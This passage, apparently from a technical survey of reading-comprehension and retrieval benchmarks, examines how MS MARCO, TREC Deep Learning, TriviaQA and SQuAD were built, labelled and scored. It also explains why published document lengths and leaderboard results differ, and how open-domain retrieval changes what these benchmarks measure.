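The system in 30th place overtakes the one in third, while the one in 115th place stays at the bottom. The method partly explains the imaginary system's low score, because most of the candidates for the new target were the real systems' first choices. It does not explain why the leading systems changed places, since their first choices were all among the candidates.

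### What the leaderboard could still show

In a 2021 paper published a few months earlier, Craswell and colleagues asked whether the top-ranked systems got there by luck or because their developers had tuned them to the test queries.

To test whether the ranking depended on luck, they drew 1,000 random samples of the queries and recalculated it each time. The leading passage system came first in 72.7% of the samples and never fell below third. They also split the queries into random halves many times, and the two halves led to the same conclusion about a pair of systems in more than 90% of cases. But every sample used the same labels, so resampling the queries cannot reveal whether a marked passage is the wrong target.

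Craswell and colleagues' test for tuning also shows how the choice of labels affects the rankings. Every team on the full-page leaderboard had to run its system on 45 extra queries that did not count toward the public score. Professional assessors had judged many results for each. With the assessors' labels, the leading system would be expected to place fifth or sixth out of about 40, depending on the metric, while the official baseline remained far behind. Craswell and colleagues suggest that some rivals did better because they had trained on earlier labels from the same assessors.

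The two papers suggest that the leaderboard separated strong systems from weak ones but was unreliable for ranking the best few. Adaptive overfitting was a risk here too because, as Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) note, every submission leaks some information about the test set. Microsoft limited each team to two submissions a month. It retired both search leaderboards on January 1, 2023. The datasets are still available, but researchers can no longer get an official score on the hidden queries.

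### How the TREC tracks judge results again

The assessors' labels came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). From 2019 to 2023, TREC's Deep Learning track used MS MARCO's passages and queries with new relevance judgments.

Teams submit their results before anyone has judged them, so they cannot tune their systems to the labels. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's judging. NIST first collected the top ten passages from each of 82 sets of results. Assessors graded them from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, 2 means that it has some answer, and 1 means that it is related but does not answer the query. A program then used these grades to find other passages likely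 to be relevant, which the assessors also graded, usually 25 at a time. NIST dropped queries with so many relevant passages that the assessors could not expect to find most of them. Of the 250 candidate queries, 76 remained.

Because the track had many graded passages per query, it could use NDCG@10, a broader score than reciprocal rank. NDCG@10 adds up the grades of the first ten results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the total by the highest possible total. A good passage earns credit even if no Bing editor saw it.

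The new judgments also help check the old ones. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST's assessors graded 46 passages that also had an MS MARCO mark. They gave 19 a 0 or a 1, meaning the passage did not answer the query. In 2020, the share was about a third. The samples are small, but they suggest that MS MARCO has wrong marks as well as missing ones.

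Even so, the two kinds of labels at first ranked passage systems in a fairly similar order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.68 in 2019 and 0.69 in 2020, but fell to 0.51 in 2021. The organizers suspect the earlier agreement arose because Bing chose the original passages using information such as billions of past queries, so the labels did not favor BM25 or any other academic method.

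### Versions 2 and 2.1

That year, the track switched to version 2 of the collection. Version 1 contained only passages that Bing had retrieved for the dataset's own queries, which is unrealistic for a search engine. For version 2, Microsoft found current text for 2.7 million of the original web addresses, added 9.2 million other pages, and extracted 138 million passages from the combined set. It carried the old marks over to the new text by matching addresses and wording.

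As a result, only pages from the original set could have a label, and some systems seem to have learned this. Original pages make up 22.5% of the version 2 pages but about 72% of the top ten results in some systems. These systems scored very well on reciprocal rank but less well on NIST's grades. When the organizers removed the newer pages from the results, tau for full-page search rose from 0.43 to 0.56. The missing labels had therefore not only added noise but also rewarded systems for favoring original pages, which did not help users.

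In 2022 the track began using queries that had not been used to build the collection, and it stopped reporting reciprocal rank. In 2023, its last year, the best results came from systems that prompted a large language model, usually to reorder passages found by a method that needed less computation. The best of these systems scored 0.699 on NDCG@10, compared with 0.597 for the best system without prompting. Nearly all the leading systems still used MS MARCO's training data at some stage.

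TREC's newer track, on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), uses version 2.1 of the collection, which is different from the 2018 question-answering dataset also called version 2.1. According to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), it consists of 113.5 million segments from the version 2 pages, after the removal of near-duplicates. The segments come from sliding a window over each page, so they resemble the chunks in an ordinary RAG system more than the hand-checked passages of 2016.

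The questions have changed even more. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 requests of two or three sentences each, which a program generated from groups of related queries. One is about how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and how equipment and training shape athletes. Systems answer in up to 400 words and cite segments for their statements. Assessors grade each segment from 0 to 4, mainly by how many parts of the request it covers, and a separate check tests whether the cited segments support each sentence. A 2025 result "on MS MARCO" may therefore have almost nothing in common with a ROUGE-L or MRR@10 score from 2019.

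### Relabeling with language models

The original labels still matter because developers train many retrievers on them. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to look for relevant passages among the hard negatives in a popular training collection. GPT-4o mini checked up to 25 hard negatives per query, and the more accurate GPT-4o rechecked the flagged queries. GPT-4o labelled at least one hard negative as relevant in 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO training examples, or 67%, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 56%. MS MARCO accounted for 92% of the affected examples across the seven datasets checked.

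The researchers then trained a retriever called E5 on different versions of the data and tested it on 16 search datasets. Its average NDCG@10 was 0.508 with the original labels and 0.515 when the newly found passages counted as relevant. On the seven datasets that were unlike the training data, the average rose from 0.425 to 0.445. Discarding the affected examples lowered the overall average slightly, to 0.506, which suggests that the queries were still useful and only the labels were wrong.

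Despite these gains, the models' judgments can be wrong. *ARHN*, a 2026 method that does the same job with open models, compared their labels with those of two human assessors, who labeled 500 pairs of queries and hard negatives and settled their disagreements by discussion. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.373 and the smallest 0.312. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary passages may be higher. At this level, a model's labels can improve training data on average, but a benchmark that relied on them alone would have the model's mistakes in place of the editors' omissions.

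## TriviaQA: trivia questions matched afterwards to long documents

In SQuAD and MS MARCO, a person wrote or marked each answer while looking at the text, whereas TriviaQA's answers came from quiz writers and a program attached the documents later. Joshi and colleagues separated the questions from the documents to avoid the bias in style and content that can arise when someone writes a question about a text they have just read. TriviaQA's documents are also much longer than those in the other two benchmarks, averaging 2,895 words in the original count.

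### Building the dataset

Joshi and colleagues collected questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They dropped questions with fewer than four tokens, which were usually too simple or too vague. The remaining questions average 14 words, and many contain several clues. One example is the question of who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organized their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. In a hand-labeled sample of 200 questions, 34% included a time frame and 73.5% specified a narrow type of answer, such as a "fragrant essential oil".

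The team then looked for documents in two places. For the web documents, they sent each question to Bing without its answer, because including it would have biased the results. They took the top 50 addresses and removed the trivia sites they had already used, along with any address containing "trivia", "question" or "answer". They downloaded the first ten pages that remained and discarded PDFs and badly formatted files.

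To collect the Wikipedia documents, the team used a program called TAGME to identify the people, places and other entities named in the question, then added the article on each one. The answer's article is therefore included only if TAGME linked something in the question to it. For the Mormon question, TAGME might find the article on Salt Lake City, but the question doesn't mention the answer, Brigham Young.

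Finally, the team discarded every document that did not contain the answer string. This left 95,956 question-answer pairs with at least one document each.

Web pages and Wikipedia articles are also scored differently. Joshi and colleagues expected web pages to repeat the same facts, so they paired each page with its question as a separate test item. They expected Wikipedia to state most facts only once, so they pooled the articles for each question, 1.8 on average, and asked the question once. A web score on the test set is therefore an average over 65,059 question-page pairs from only 9,509 questions, and a question with ten pages counts ten times.

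### Documents that contain the answer but do not support it

The dataset relies on distant supervision, the assumption that a document supports an answer if it contains the answer's words. Nobody marked where the answer was in the documents or confirmed that they answered the question.

Joshi and colleagues show how this can fail with a question about which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean Sea. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. One document answers the question by stating that the failed campaign inspired a 1957 novel of that name and the 1961 film. Another might say only that *The Guns of Navarone* is a 1961 war film directed by J. Lee Thompson. It would pass the filter because it contains the answer string, but it never connects the film to the campaign, so a reader could guess the answer from the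 date and the type of film but not confirm it.

To measure how often the assumption holds, the team asked an annotator to answer 986 Wikipedia questions and 1,345 web questions from their documents. The annotator had to abstain if the documents lacked the necessary facts, but did not need to confirm every clue. For the Mormon question, it was enough to read that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City. The documents supported the answer for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. The paper also uses these figures as its human scores.

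These percentages limit what a system can score by reading alone. A perfect reader that used only the Wikipedia documents would answer about 80% of the questions, and any further points would have to come from memory or guessing. Guessing can work well because the answer string always appears somewhere in the documents and the type of answer is often clear from the question. A system that answered every supported question correctly and guessed a quarter of the others correctly would score 79.7 + 0.25 × 20.3, or about 84.8. If it abstained on the unsupported questions, as the annotator did, it would score 79.7. SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for abstaining, but TriviaQA does not, so a system can gain points on TriviaQA with answers that the documents do not support.

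Even when a document supports the answer, many of the places where the answer appears may not. Swayamdipta, Parikh and Kwiatkowski (2017), in *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades*, report that answers and their alternative names occur almost 15 times per document on average. One of their example questions is which US artist married Lee Krasner in 1945. In Krasner's Wikipedia article, the answer, Jackson Pollock, first appears in a sentence about her losing interest in a geometric style, more than 3,000 words before the passage about their wedding.

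This matters for training, because a system needs to know which occurrence to learn from. Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter*, trained the same type of model under three assumptions and tested it on the Wikipedia development set:

| Assumption about the answer string | EM |
|---|---|
| Every occurrence is a correct answer | 61.2 |
| Every paragraph containing the string has at least one correct occurrence | 68.4 |
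| The document has at least one correct occurrence | 70.8 |

All three cases used the same text and model, so the 9.6-point difference came from how the researchers interpreted the unverified labels. The weakest assumption worked best because it let the model ignore misleading paragraphs.

Joshi and colleagues also released the questions that their annotator had answered correctly as separate "verified" sets. These contain 881 Wikipedia questions and 1,055 web questions, more than the reported percentages imply (79.7% of 986 is about 786), and the paper does not explain the difference. Systems score higher on the verified questions, and the gap is wider for better systems:

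| System, on Wikipedia test questions | Year | EM, all questions | EM, verified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, in Joshi and colleagues | 2017 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Swayamdipta and colleagues | 2017 | 51.6 | 58.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2020 | 72.1 | 82.2 |

We would expect this if missing evidence holds back good systems more than poor ones. We can also use the last row to estimate roughly how often a system gets credit for answers its documents don't support. If 79.7% of the questions have supporting documents and the 2020 system answers 82.2% of those correctly, they contribute 65.5 points to its score. The other 6.6 points must then come from the unsupported questions, so it got about a third of them right. The true share could be quite different, because the verified questions are a small sample and may be easier in other ways.

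The verified sets are not entirely clean either. Min and colleagues read 50 verified Wikipedia questions from the development set with their documents and judged six (12%) unanswerable. They may have applied a stricter standard than the original annotator, who could ignore some of the clues.

### Which version a paper means by "TriviaQA"

A result "on TriviaQA" can refer to any of several question sets. The first four rows below come from Joshi and colleagues, and the last comes from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models.

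| Version | Training questions | Development questions | Test questions | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 61,888 | 7,993 | 7,701 | Articles on entities in the question, pooled |
| Web | 76,496 | 9,951 | 9,509 | Pages found by Bing, one at a time |
| Wikipedia, verified | none | 297 | 584 | Articles that the annotator answered from |
| Web, verified | none | 322 | 733 | Pages that the annotator answered from |
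| Unfiltered | 87,622 | 11,313 | 10,832 | Some lack the answer string |

The unfiltered version keeps documents that do not contain the answer, and questions for which no document contains it. Joshi and colleagues count 110,495 question-answer pairs in it, while the Hugging Face copy has 109,767. They recommend this version for open-domain question answering, because a real search also returns pages without the answer. In the filtered versions, a program given the answer has already removed those pages.

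Hugging Face also offers a reading comprehension version that joins the Wikipedia and web sets. Its development set has 17,944 rows, but most of the questions appear twice. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports 9,961 questions after removing duplicates, so nearly every Wikipedia question is also in the web set. These questions count double unless the tester removes the duplicates.

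Papers that use TriviaQA as a closed-book test, without the documents, don't all use the same questions either. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) used 7,993 questions, the size of the Wikipedia development set. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) started from 9,960 questions in the joined set, while *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) randomly sampled 500 questions from that set.

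### Aliases and accepted answers

Quiz sites usually give one answer, but a correct reply can take several forms. About 93% of TriviaQA's answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and for these the scoring program also accepts the aliases Wikipedia lists for the article. For the Krasner question, "Jackson Pollock", "Pollock" and "Pollock, Jackson" all count as correct. Swayamdipta and colleagues report an average of 16 aliases per answer. The other 7% of answers are numbers and free text, which have only one accepted form.

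A system needs to match only one of TriviaQA's aliases, as with SQuAD's reference answers. But people wrote SQuAD's references for the specific question, whereas TriviaQA's aliases belong to a Wikipedia article and may not answer the question. *LLM Microscope* (2025) prints the list for a question about which Bond film had a title song by Rita Coolidge. The answer is *Octopussy*, and the list includes "Octopussy" and "Octopussy (film)", but also the characters Kamal Khan, General Orlov and Penelope Smallbone, and "List of Bond girls in Octopussy". For a question whose answer is the Isle of Sheppey, the list includes "Shurland Hall", a house on the island.

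The likely cause is Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from one title to an article with a different title. Some redirects are alternative names, while others are minor topics without their own article.

False aliases probably have little effect on scores, since a system is unlikely to reply "General Orlov" when asked for a film. They do more harm in training. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the answer is the comedian Joan Rivers and the aliases include her book *Diary of a Mad Diva*. A paragraph that mentions only the book then counts as containing the answer, so a system may learn to pick the book's title.

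Papers also apply the lists differently. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* requires the whole response to match an accepted answer after normalization. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* accepts any response that contains an alias, the looser rule Gu and colleagues applied to SQuAD. *CHORD* (2026), which uses TriviaQA to test methods for detecting false answers, keeps the full lists because a correct answer may not match the main form.

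### How the questions compare with SQuAD's

Joshi and colleagues labeled 100 pairs of questions and evidence from each source by the kind of reading the questions required, using much the same overlapping categories as Rajpurkar and colleagues used for SQuAD.

| What the reader has to deal with | TriviaQA, Wikipedia | TriviaQA, web | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 41% | 39% | 33.3% |
| Outside knowledge | 17% | 17% | 9.1% |
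| Different sentence structure | 69% | 65% | 64.1% |
| Information from several sentences | 40% | 35% | 13.6% |

The outside knowledge needed is often simple. One question asks for the female member of the pop duo Eurythmics. The document names Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart without giving their sex, so the reader has to know that Annie is usually a woman's name.

The largest difference is in questions that require information from several sentences, which are about three times as common in TriviaQA. For example, one question asks who starred in and directed the 1993 film *A Bronx Tale*. Robert De Niro's name appears in a headline about a Broadway musical, and the next sentence says that "the actor" starred in and directed the film, so the reader has to connect the two.

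The other differences are small and could be due to chance, given samples of 100 and 192 questions. The evidence that TriviaQA's questions are worded less like their documents is therefore weaker than the evidence that answering them requires more sentences.

Min and colleagues' hand counts support the second claim. 32% of the TriviaQA questions needed two or more sentences to answer, compared with 8% for SQuAD, but only 4% needed three or more. Although the documents run to hundreds of sentences, a typical question can be answered from one or two of them.

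### The 2017 baseline

Joshi and colleagues tested BiDAF, one of the best systems on SQuAD at the time, on TriviaQA. BiDAF was designed for paragraphs as short as SQuAD's and could not handle whole documents, so the team made several changes.

First, they kept only the first 800 words of each document. Splitting documents into smaller pieces had lowered accuracy because most pieces did not contain the answer. Second, since nobody had marked the correct spans, they trained BiDAF to pick the first occurrence of the answer string. As in the Krasner example, that occurrence may have nothing to do with the question. Third, to save time, they trained only on documents in which the answer appeared within the first 400 tokens. If a Wikipedia question had several articles, BiDAF made a prediction for each, and the team added up the confidence scores for each candidate answer and chose the answer with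 the highest total.

The TriviaQA paper also tested two simpler methods. One picked a random entity linked to the question's Wikipedia articles. The other was a classifier that ranked candidate answers using features of the surrounding text.

| EM on the test set | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Random entity | 12.7 | not tested |
| Classifier | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| BiDAF | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Highest possible score with 800 words | 82.8 | 83.0 |

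BiDAF had scored about 68 EM on SQuAD, so its score fell by nearly 28 points. The cut at 800 words can explain at most part of this drop, as the last row of the table shows. The truncated text still contained the answer string for 82.8% of the Wikipedia questions, and BiDAF got fewer than half of those right. Even if it had also correctly answered every question whose answer lay beyond the cut, it would have scored 40.3 + 17.2 = 57.5, still more than 10 points below its SQuAD score.

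This calculation misses some of the harm done by cutting documents, because the answer string may appear in the first 800 words while the passage that supports it comes later. A system that reads further could then do better. Missing evidence can also lower scores, but BiDAF did poorly even on the verified questions, where a person had been able to find the answer. It scored 44.9 on the verified Wikipedia questions and 49.5 on the verified web questions.

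Joshi and colleagues then examined 100 of BiDAF's wrong answers on the Wikipedia development set. In three cases the reference answer was wrong, in three the system had given a valid answer that was missing from the list, and in 12 it was partly right. They assigned the other errors to these categories, some of which overlap:

| Cause of the error | Errors out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 29 |
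| No document had enough evidence | 19 |
| The answer required several sentences | 18 |
| The answer was in the part cut off | 15 |
| The document named similar entities | 11 |
| The system answered from the wrong document | 7 |

One paraphrase error came from a question about Truman Capote's last name before his stepfather adopted him. The document gives his name at birth as "Truman Streckfus Persons" and later describes the adoption, but never states the answer in the question's wording. An error in the similar-entities category came from a question about the TV series in which Rebecca Front plays Chief Superintendent Innocent. The document lists all her roles, so it contains many plausible titles.

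Document length was one of several causes of error. It directly explains the 15 errors in which the answer was cut off, and it probably contributed to some of the errors involving similar entities, since a longer text names more of them. But paraphrase caused nearly twice as many errors as truncation, and it can confuse a system even in a single paragraph. Reading more of the document would not help with the 19 questions whose documents lacked the evidence. BiDAF also did worse on longer questions, answering 50% of those with five words or fewer but only 32% of those with 20 or more.

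## How long the documents are, and why published figures differ

TriviaQA has by far the longest documents of the three datasets, if a document means one MS MARCO passage, one SQuAD paragraph, and one TriviaQA web page or article. Veturi, Vaichal and colleagues (2024) sampled all three at random for *RAG based Question-Answering for Contextual Response Prediction System* and found that documents averaged 59 tokens in MS MARCO, 94 in SQuAD and 4,321 in TriviaQA. Other papers give very different lengths, and in one of them SQuAD's documents are longer than TriviaQA's.

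Some of these papers measured the texts roughly as the datasets supply them. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of neural search methods, counted the words in MS MARCO's passages and full web pages. *EviRerank* (2024), which presents a reranking method, gives the pages' length in tokens of the language model Llama 2. Efimov and colleagues measured SQuAD's paragraphs to compare them with their Russian dataset.

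Other researchers combined or shortened the texts. *RoR* (2021) and *LongT5* (2021), which introduced systems for reading long inputs, report the length of everything supplied with a TriviaQA question, which can be several documents. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) joined the texts for each question and kept the first 800 tokens. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) converted five datasets to SQuAD's file format. Two studies of how to split documents for retrieval used longer versions of SQuAD. *Rethinking Chunk Size for Long-Document Retrieval* (Bhat, Rudat and colleagues, 2025) stitched SQuAD's texts together, and *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) apparently used whole Wikipedia articles.

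| Dataset | Text measured | Average length | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Passage | 56.3 | words | *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* |
| MS MARCO | Passage, sample | 58.8 | tokens | Veturi and colleagues |
| MS MARCO | Full web page | 1,131 | words | *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* |
| MS MARCO | Full web page | 1,958 | Llama 2 tokens | *EviRerank* |
| MS MARCO, version 2 | Full web page | 3,782 | Llama 2 tokens | *EviRerank* |
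| SQuAD | Paragraph, sample | 94.2 | tokens | Veturi and colleagues |
| SQuAD | Paragraph, training set | 116.6 | tokens | Efimov and colleagues |
| SQuAD | Paragraph, development set | 122.8 | tokens | Efimov and colleagues |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Paragraph | 120 | words | Sen and Saffari |
| SQuAD | Paragraph | 137 | tokens | Fisch and colleagues |
| SQuAD | Stitched document | 7,998 | tokens | Bhat and colleagues |
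| SQuAD | Whole article, 100 documents | 29,971 | not stated, probably characters | Śmigielski and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Document | 2,895 | words | Joshi and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Document, sample | 4,321 | tokens | Veturi and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Document, 1,000 documents | 14,239 | not stated, probably characters | Śmigielski and colleagues |
| TriviaQA, web | Joined text, first 800 tokens | 784 | tokens | Fisch and colleagues |
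| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | Article in SQuAD format | 746 | words | Sen and Saffari |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | Whole input for a question | 11,222 | tokens | *RoR* |
| TriviaQA | Whole input for a question | 69,083 | tokens | *LongT5* |

### What counts as a document

The largest differences between published figures come from what each paper counts as a document. For SQuAD, this can be either a paragraph or a whole Wikipedia article. Śmigielski's team wanted long texts because short ones hardly need splitting. With whole articles as documents, SQuAD averages 29,971 and TriviaQA 14,239, although TriviaQA's documents are usually reported as longer than SQuAD's.

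The column with these figures has no unit, but the paper's results suggest that they are character counts. One of the splitting programs could not process texts of more than a million characters. It failed on every dataset whose longest document is listed at over a million and ran on all the others listed, including TriviaQA, whose longest document is listed at 430,874. If that figure were in words, the document would have had more than two million characters and the program should have failed.

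The SQuAD figure of 29,971 characters also fits the dataset's paragraph counts and lengths. SQuAD has 23,215 paragraphs from 536 articles, or about 43 per article. According to Efimov and colleagues, a training paragraph averages 735.8 characters, so an article should have about 31,600. The same paragraphs average 116.6 tokens, or 6.3 characters per token. At that rate, the SQuAD articles average roughly 4,750 words and the TriviaQA documents 2,260. So SQuAD's articles really are about twice as long as the TriviaQA documents in this sample, even though its paragraphs are much shorter.

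Bhat and colleagues had too few datasets with long documents, so they joined shorter texts until each document had at least 50,000 characters. This produced 306 SQuAD documents with an average of 7,998 tokens, or nearly 70 ordinary paragraphs, so the average reflects the minimum length they chose rather than the length of SQuAD's original texts.

For MS MARCO, the document length depends on whether a document means a passage or the web page it came from, which is about 20 times as long. The passage collection contains only part of the pages' text. It has about 2.5 passages per page, or some 140 words, roughly an eighth of the average page. These figures are approximate because Microsoft collected the full pages later. Bajaj and colleagues warn that by then the text had probably changed on some pages and about 300,000 pages were no longer available.

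In MS MARCO's original question-answering task, the ten or so passages for each question totalled about 560 words, nearly five times the length of a SQuAD paragraph. The word "passage" can be misleading because *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) uses it for all the text supplied with a question, which may be one document or several.

### Joined and shortened versions of TriviaQA

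TriviaQA's original average of 2,895 words seems to describe only the web version. Joshi and colleagues list it beside a total of 662,659 documents, which is the number of question-page pairs in that version. The Wikipedia version has another 138,538 question-article pairs, and its articles appear to be longer. The 11,222 tokens reported in *RoR* cover an average of 1.8 articles per question, or about 6,200 tokens per article.

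The figure of 69,083 tokens in *LongT5* is harder to explain. The paper's question counts match the unfiltered version of TriviaQA, which has about 6.7 documents per question. At 2,895 words per document and 1.3 tokens per word, the total would be about 25,000 tokens. Longer Wikipedia articles could account for some of the remaining 44,000. The LongT5 models tested on TriviaQA took inputs of only about 16,000 tokens, so the figure describes the length of the data rather than the models' inputs.

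TriviaQA texts in the MRQA version average 784 tokens with a limit of 800, so nearly all of them must have reached the limit. The average is therefore almost useless for estimating the length of the original pages. Fisch and colleagues also required the answer to appear in the text that remained, which is probably the main reason their training set has 61,688 questions, compared with 76,496 in the original web version.

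Sen and Saffari report a similar average of 746 words for TriviaQA's Wikipedia articles. That is far too short for whole articles, so they were probably cut at about 800 words, as Joshi's team did for BiDAF. In both shortened versions, TriviaQA's texts are only about six times as long as SQuAD's. Doing well on them does not show that a system can handle TriviaQA's full documents.

Some inputs contain text that has nothing to do with the question. *A Training-Free Length Extrapolation Approach for LLMs* (2025) gives an average of 8,209 words for TriviaQA in LongBench, a collection of tests for models that read long inputs. It lists the task as "few shot", which means solved examples come before the real question. These examples make the input longer but contain no evidence for the answer.

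### Words, tokens and averages

The same count can be labelled as tokens or as words. Efimov and colleagues report that SQuAD's training paragraphs average 116.6 tokens, while *DRCD* (2018), a paper on a Chinese reading dataset, gives SQuAD's average as 116.63 words. Both probably split the text at spaces. Fisch and colleagues report a higher figure, 137 tokens, possibly because their program counted punctuation marks separately.

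Language models split text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, so a document usually has more tokens than words. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* reports an average of 1,131 words per MS MARCO page, and *EviRerank* reports an average of 1,958 tokens for the same number of pages, 3,213,835. That is 173 tokens per 100 words, compared with about 130 for ordinary English. The difference may be because web pages contain addresses, codes and numbers, which models split into many tokens.

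TriviaQA's averages of 2,895 words and 4,321 tokens more likely differ because Veturi and colleagues sampled different documents than because they used a different unit. The "tokens" they counted seem to be close to words. Their average for MS MARCO passages is only 4% above the survey's word count, and their average for SQuAD is below everyone else's. Their TriviaQA documents may have come from the Wikipedia version. They had 3,530 documents for 4,087 questions, so some questions shared a document, as we would expect with Wikipedia articles.

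Their SQuAD average of 94 remains puzzling. They sampled 5,000 documents from a dataset with about 21,000 public paragraphs, so chance probably doesn't explain an average that is 20% too low. The counting method doesn't obviously explain it either, because their questions average 10.3 tokens, about the same as in Efimov's count.

Document lengths also vary widely around the average. MS MARCO's web pages have a mean length of 1,131 words but a median of 584. The longest has 333,757 words, according to *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking* (2021). For TriviaQA, *LongT5* reports a median input of 45,011 tokens, a third below the mean, and a maximum of 1,174,918. Because a few documents are this long, the average of a small sample can easily differ from that of the full dataset.

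### What the lengths mean for a RAG system

Suppose a RAG system retrieves five whole documents and puts them in a language model's input. The averages from Veturi and colleagues are convenient here because one team measured all three datasets:

| Dataset | Tokens in five documents | Average answer, in tokens | Document tokens per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 294 | 14.37 | 4 |
| SQuAD | 471 | 2.59 | 36 |
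| TriviaQA | 21,607 | 1.67 | 2,588 |

If these tokens are closer to words, a language model's tokenizer would produce about 30% more tokens, or roughly 28,000 for TriviaQA. The model would then have to process over 70 times as much text for a TriviaQA question as for an MS MARCO question.

The last column roughly shows how much text surrounds the answer. A SQuAD answer takes up about one token in 36 of its paragraph, and a TriviaQA answer about one in 2,600 of its document. The MS MARCO ratio is less meaningful because people wrote those answers in their own words. TriviaQA's ratio counts the answer only once, but answers and their aliases appear almost 15 times per document, so the share of text that names the answer is closer to one token in 170.

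These ratios also depend on the version of the dataset. In the stitched SQuAD documents, the average answer is 3.9 tokens long, or about 1/2,050 of the document, which is nearly as small a share as in TriviaQA. The questions and answers still come from SQuAD, and only the amount of surrounding text has changed.

Most RAG systems would split the TriviaQA documents. The simplest method used by Śmigielski and colleagues has 512-token chunks that overlap by 50 tokens, which would split a 4,321-token document into ten chunks. An average MS MARCO passage or SQuAD paragraph fits in one. A model given five chunks reads at most 2,560 tokens, much less than with whole documents, but the retriever has to find the right part of the document as well as the right document. Systems that search all of Wikipedia often cut it into 100-word passages whichever dataset the questions come from, so the length of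 the original evidence documents hardly matters.

### What a paper should report

A length figure is usable only if the paper states which version and part of the dataset it covers, what counts as one document, and the unit, with the tokenizer named if the unit is tokens. For TriviaQA, the paper also needs to say whether the researchers joined the documents for each question or cut them. A median and the number of documents measured help readers judge whether a few very long texts have raised the average.

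Giving characters as well as tokens makes a figure easier to check. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) reports both for HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document, with an average of 5,240 characters and 1,310 tokens. That is exactly four characters per token, a common rule of thumb, so the token figure may be an estimate rather than a count. The table of lengths in *LongT5* gives the type of tokenizer, the mean, the median and the maximum, but not which documents make up an input, so readers cannot tell why its TriviaQA average is six times the one in *RoR*.

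## The same questions asked of all Wikipedia

A long evidence document can make a question harder only if the system has to read it. In open-domain tests, researchers withhold a dataset's texts and usually have the system search English Wikipedia instead. This changes what SQuAD and TriviaQA measure and removes the difference in document length between them.

### How DrQA searches and reads

DrQA, the system Chen and colleagues built, has a simple retriever. It converts the question and each of the five million articles into word counts, gives rare words more weight, and finds the articles that best match the question. It also counts pairs of neighboring words, so word order has some influence. Adding the pairs raised the share of SQuAD questions whose answer text appeared in the top five articles from 76.1% to 77.8%. Wikipedia's own search engine reached 62.7%.

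The reader is a neural network that looks for the answer in the paragraphs of those five articles. For each word, it receives a numerical representation of the word's meaning and some extra features, such as whether the word also occurs in the question. It estimates how likely each word is to begin or end the answer, then picks the span with the best combined score across all the paragraphs. Without the two features that compare the paragraph's words with the question's, F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 78.8 to 59.4, so this reader also relied heavily on similarity between the two.

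Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy on SQuAD with less and less help:

| What DrQA received | EM |
|---|---|
| The right paragraph | 69.5 |
| The right article | 49.4 |
| All of Wikipedia | 27.1 |

Nearly half of the loss occurs within the right article, where the reader has to choose among dozens of paragraphs on the same subject. The retriever's failures explain only part of the rest. If DrQA had correctly answered 49.4% of the questions for which it found the answer text, it would have scored 0.778 × 49.4, or about 38. It scored 11 points less, probably because the reader took wrong answers from the other articles and because some articles contained the answer text only by chance.

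Some SQuAD questions also make little sense without their paragraph. One asks which AAA auto club, other than the one in Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide", but doesn't explain what the divide is, so the answer would be hard to find even with an excellent search engine.

### The case against SQuAD for learned retrieval

A retriever that counts words misses paraphrases, so researchers tried to train retrievers on questions and answers. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) split Wikipedia into 13 million blocks and trained a neural network to represent each one as 128 numbers. They first trained it to match sentences to the passages they came from, then trained it on question-answer pairs that didn't mark which passage held the evidence.

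They compared this retriever with BM25 on five datasets, using the same type of reader for both:

| Dataset | Source of the questions | EM, BM25 | EM, learned retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTREC | Search logs and other real queries | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz writers who knew the answer | 47.1 | 45.0 |
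| SQuAD | Workers who knew the answer and saw the text | 33.2 | 20.2 |
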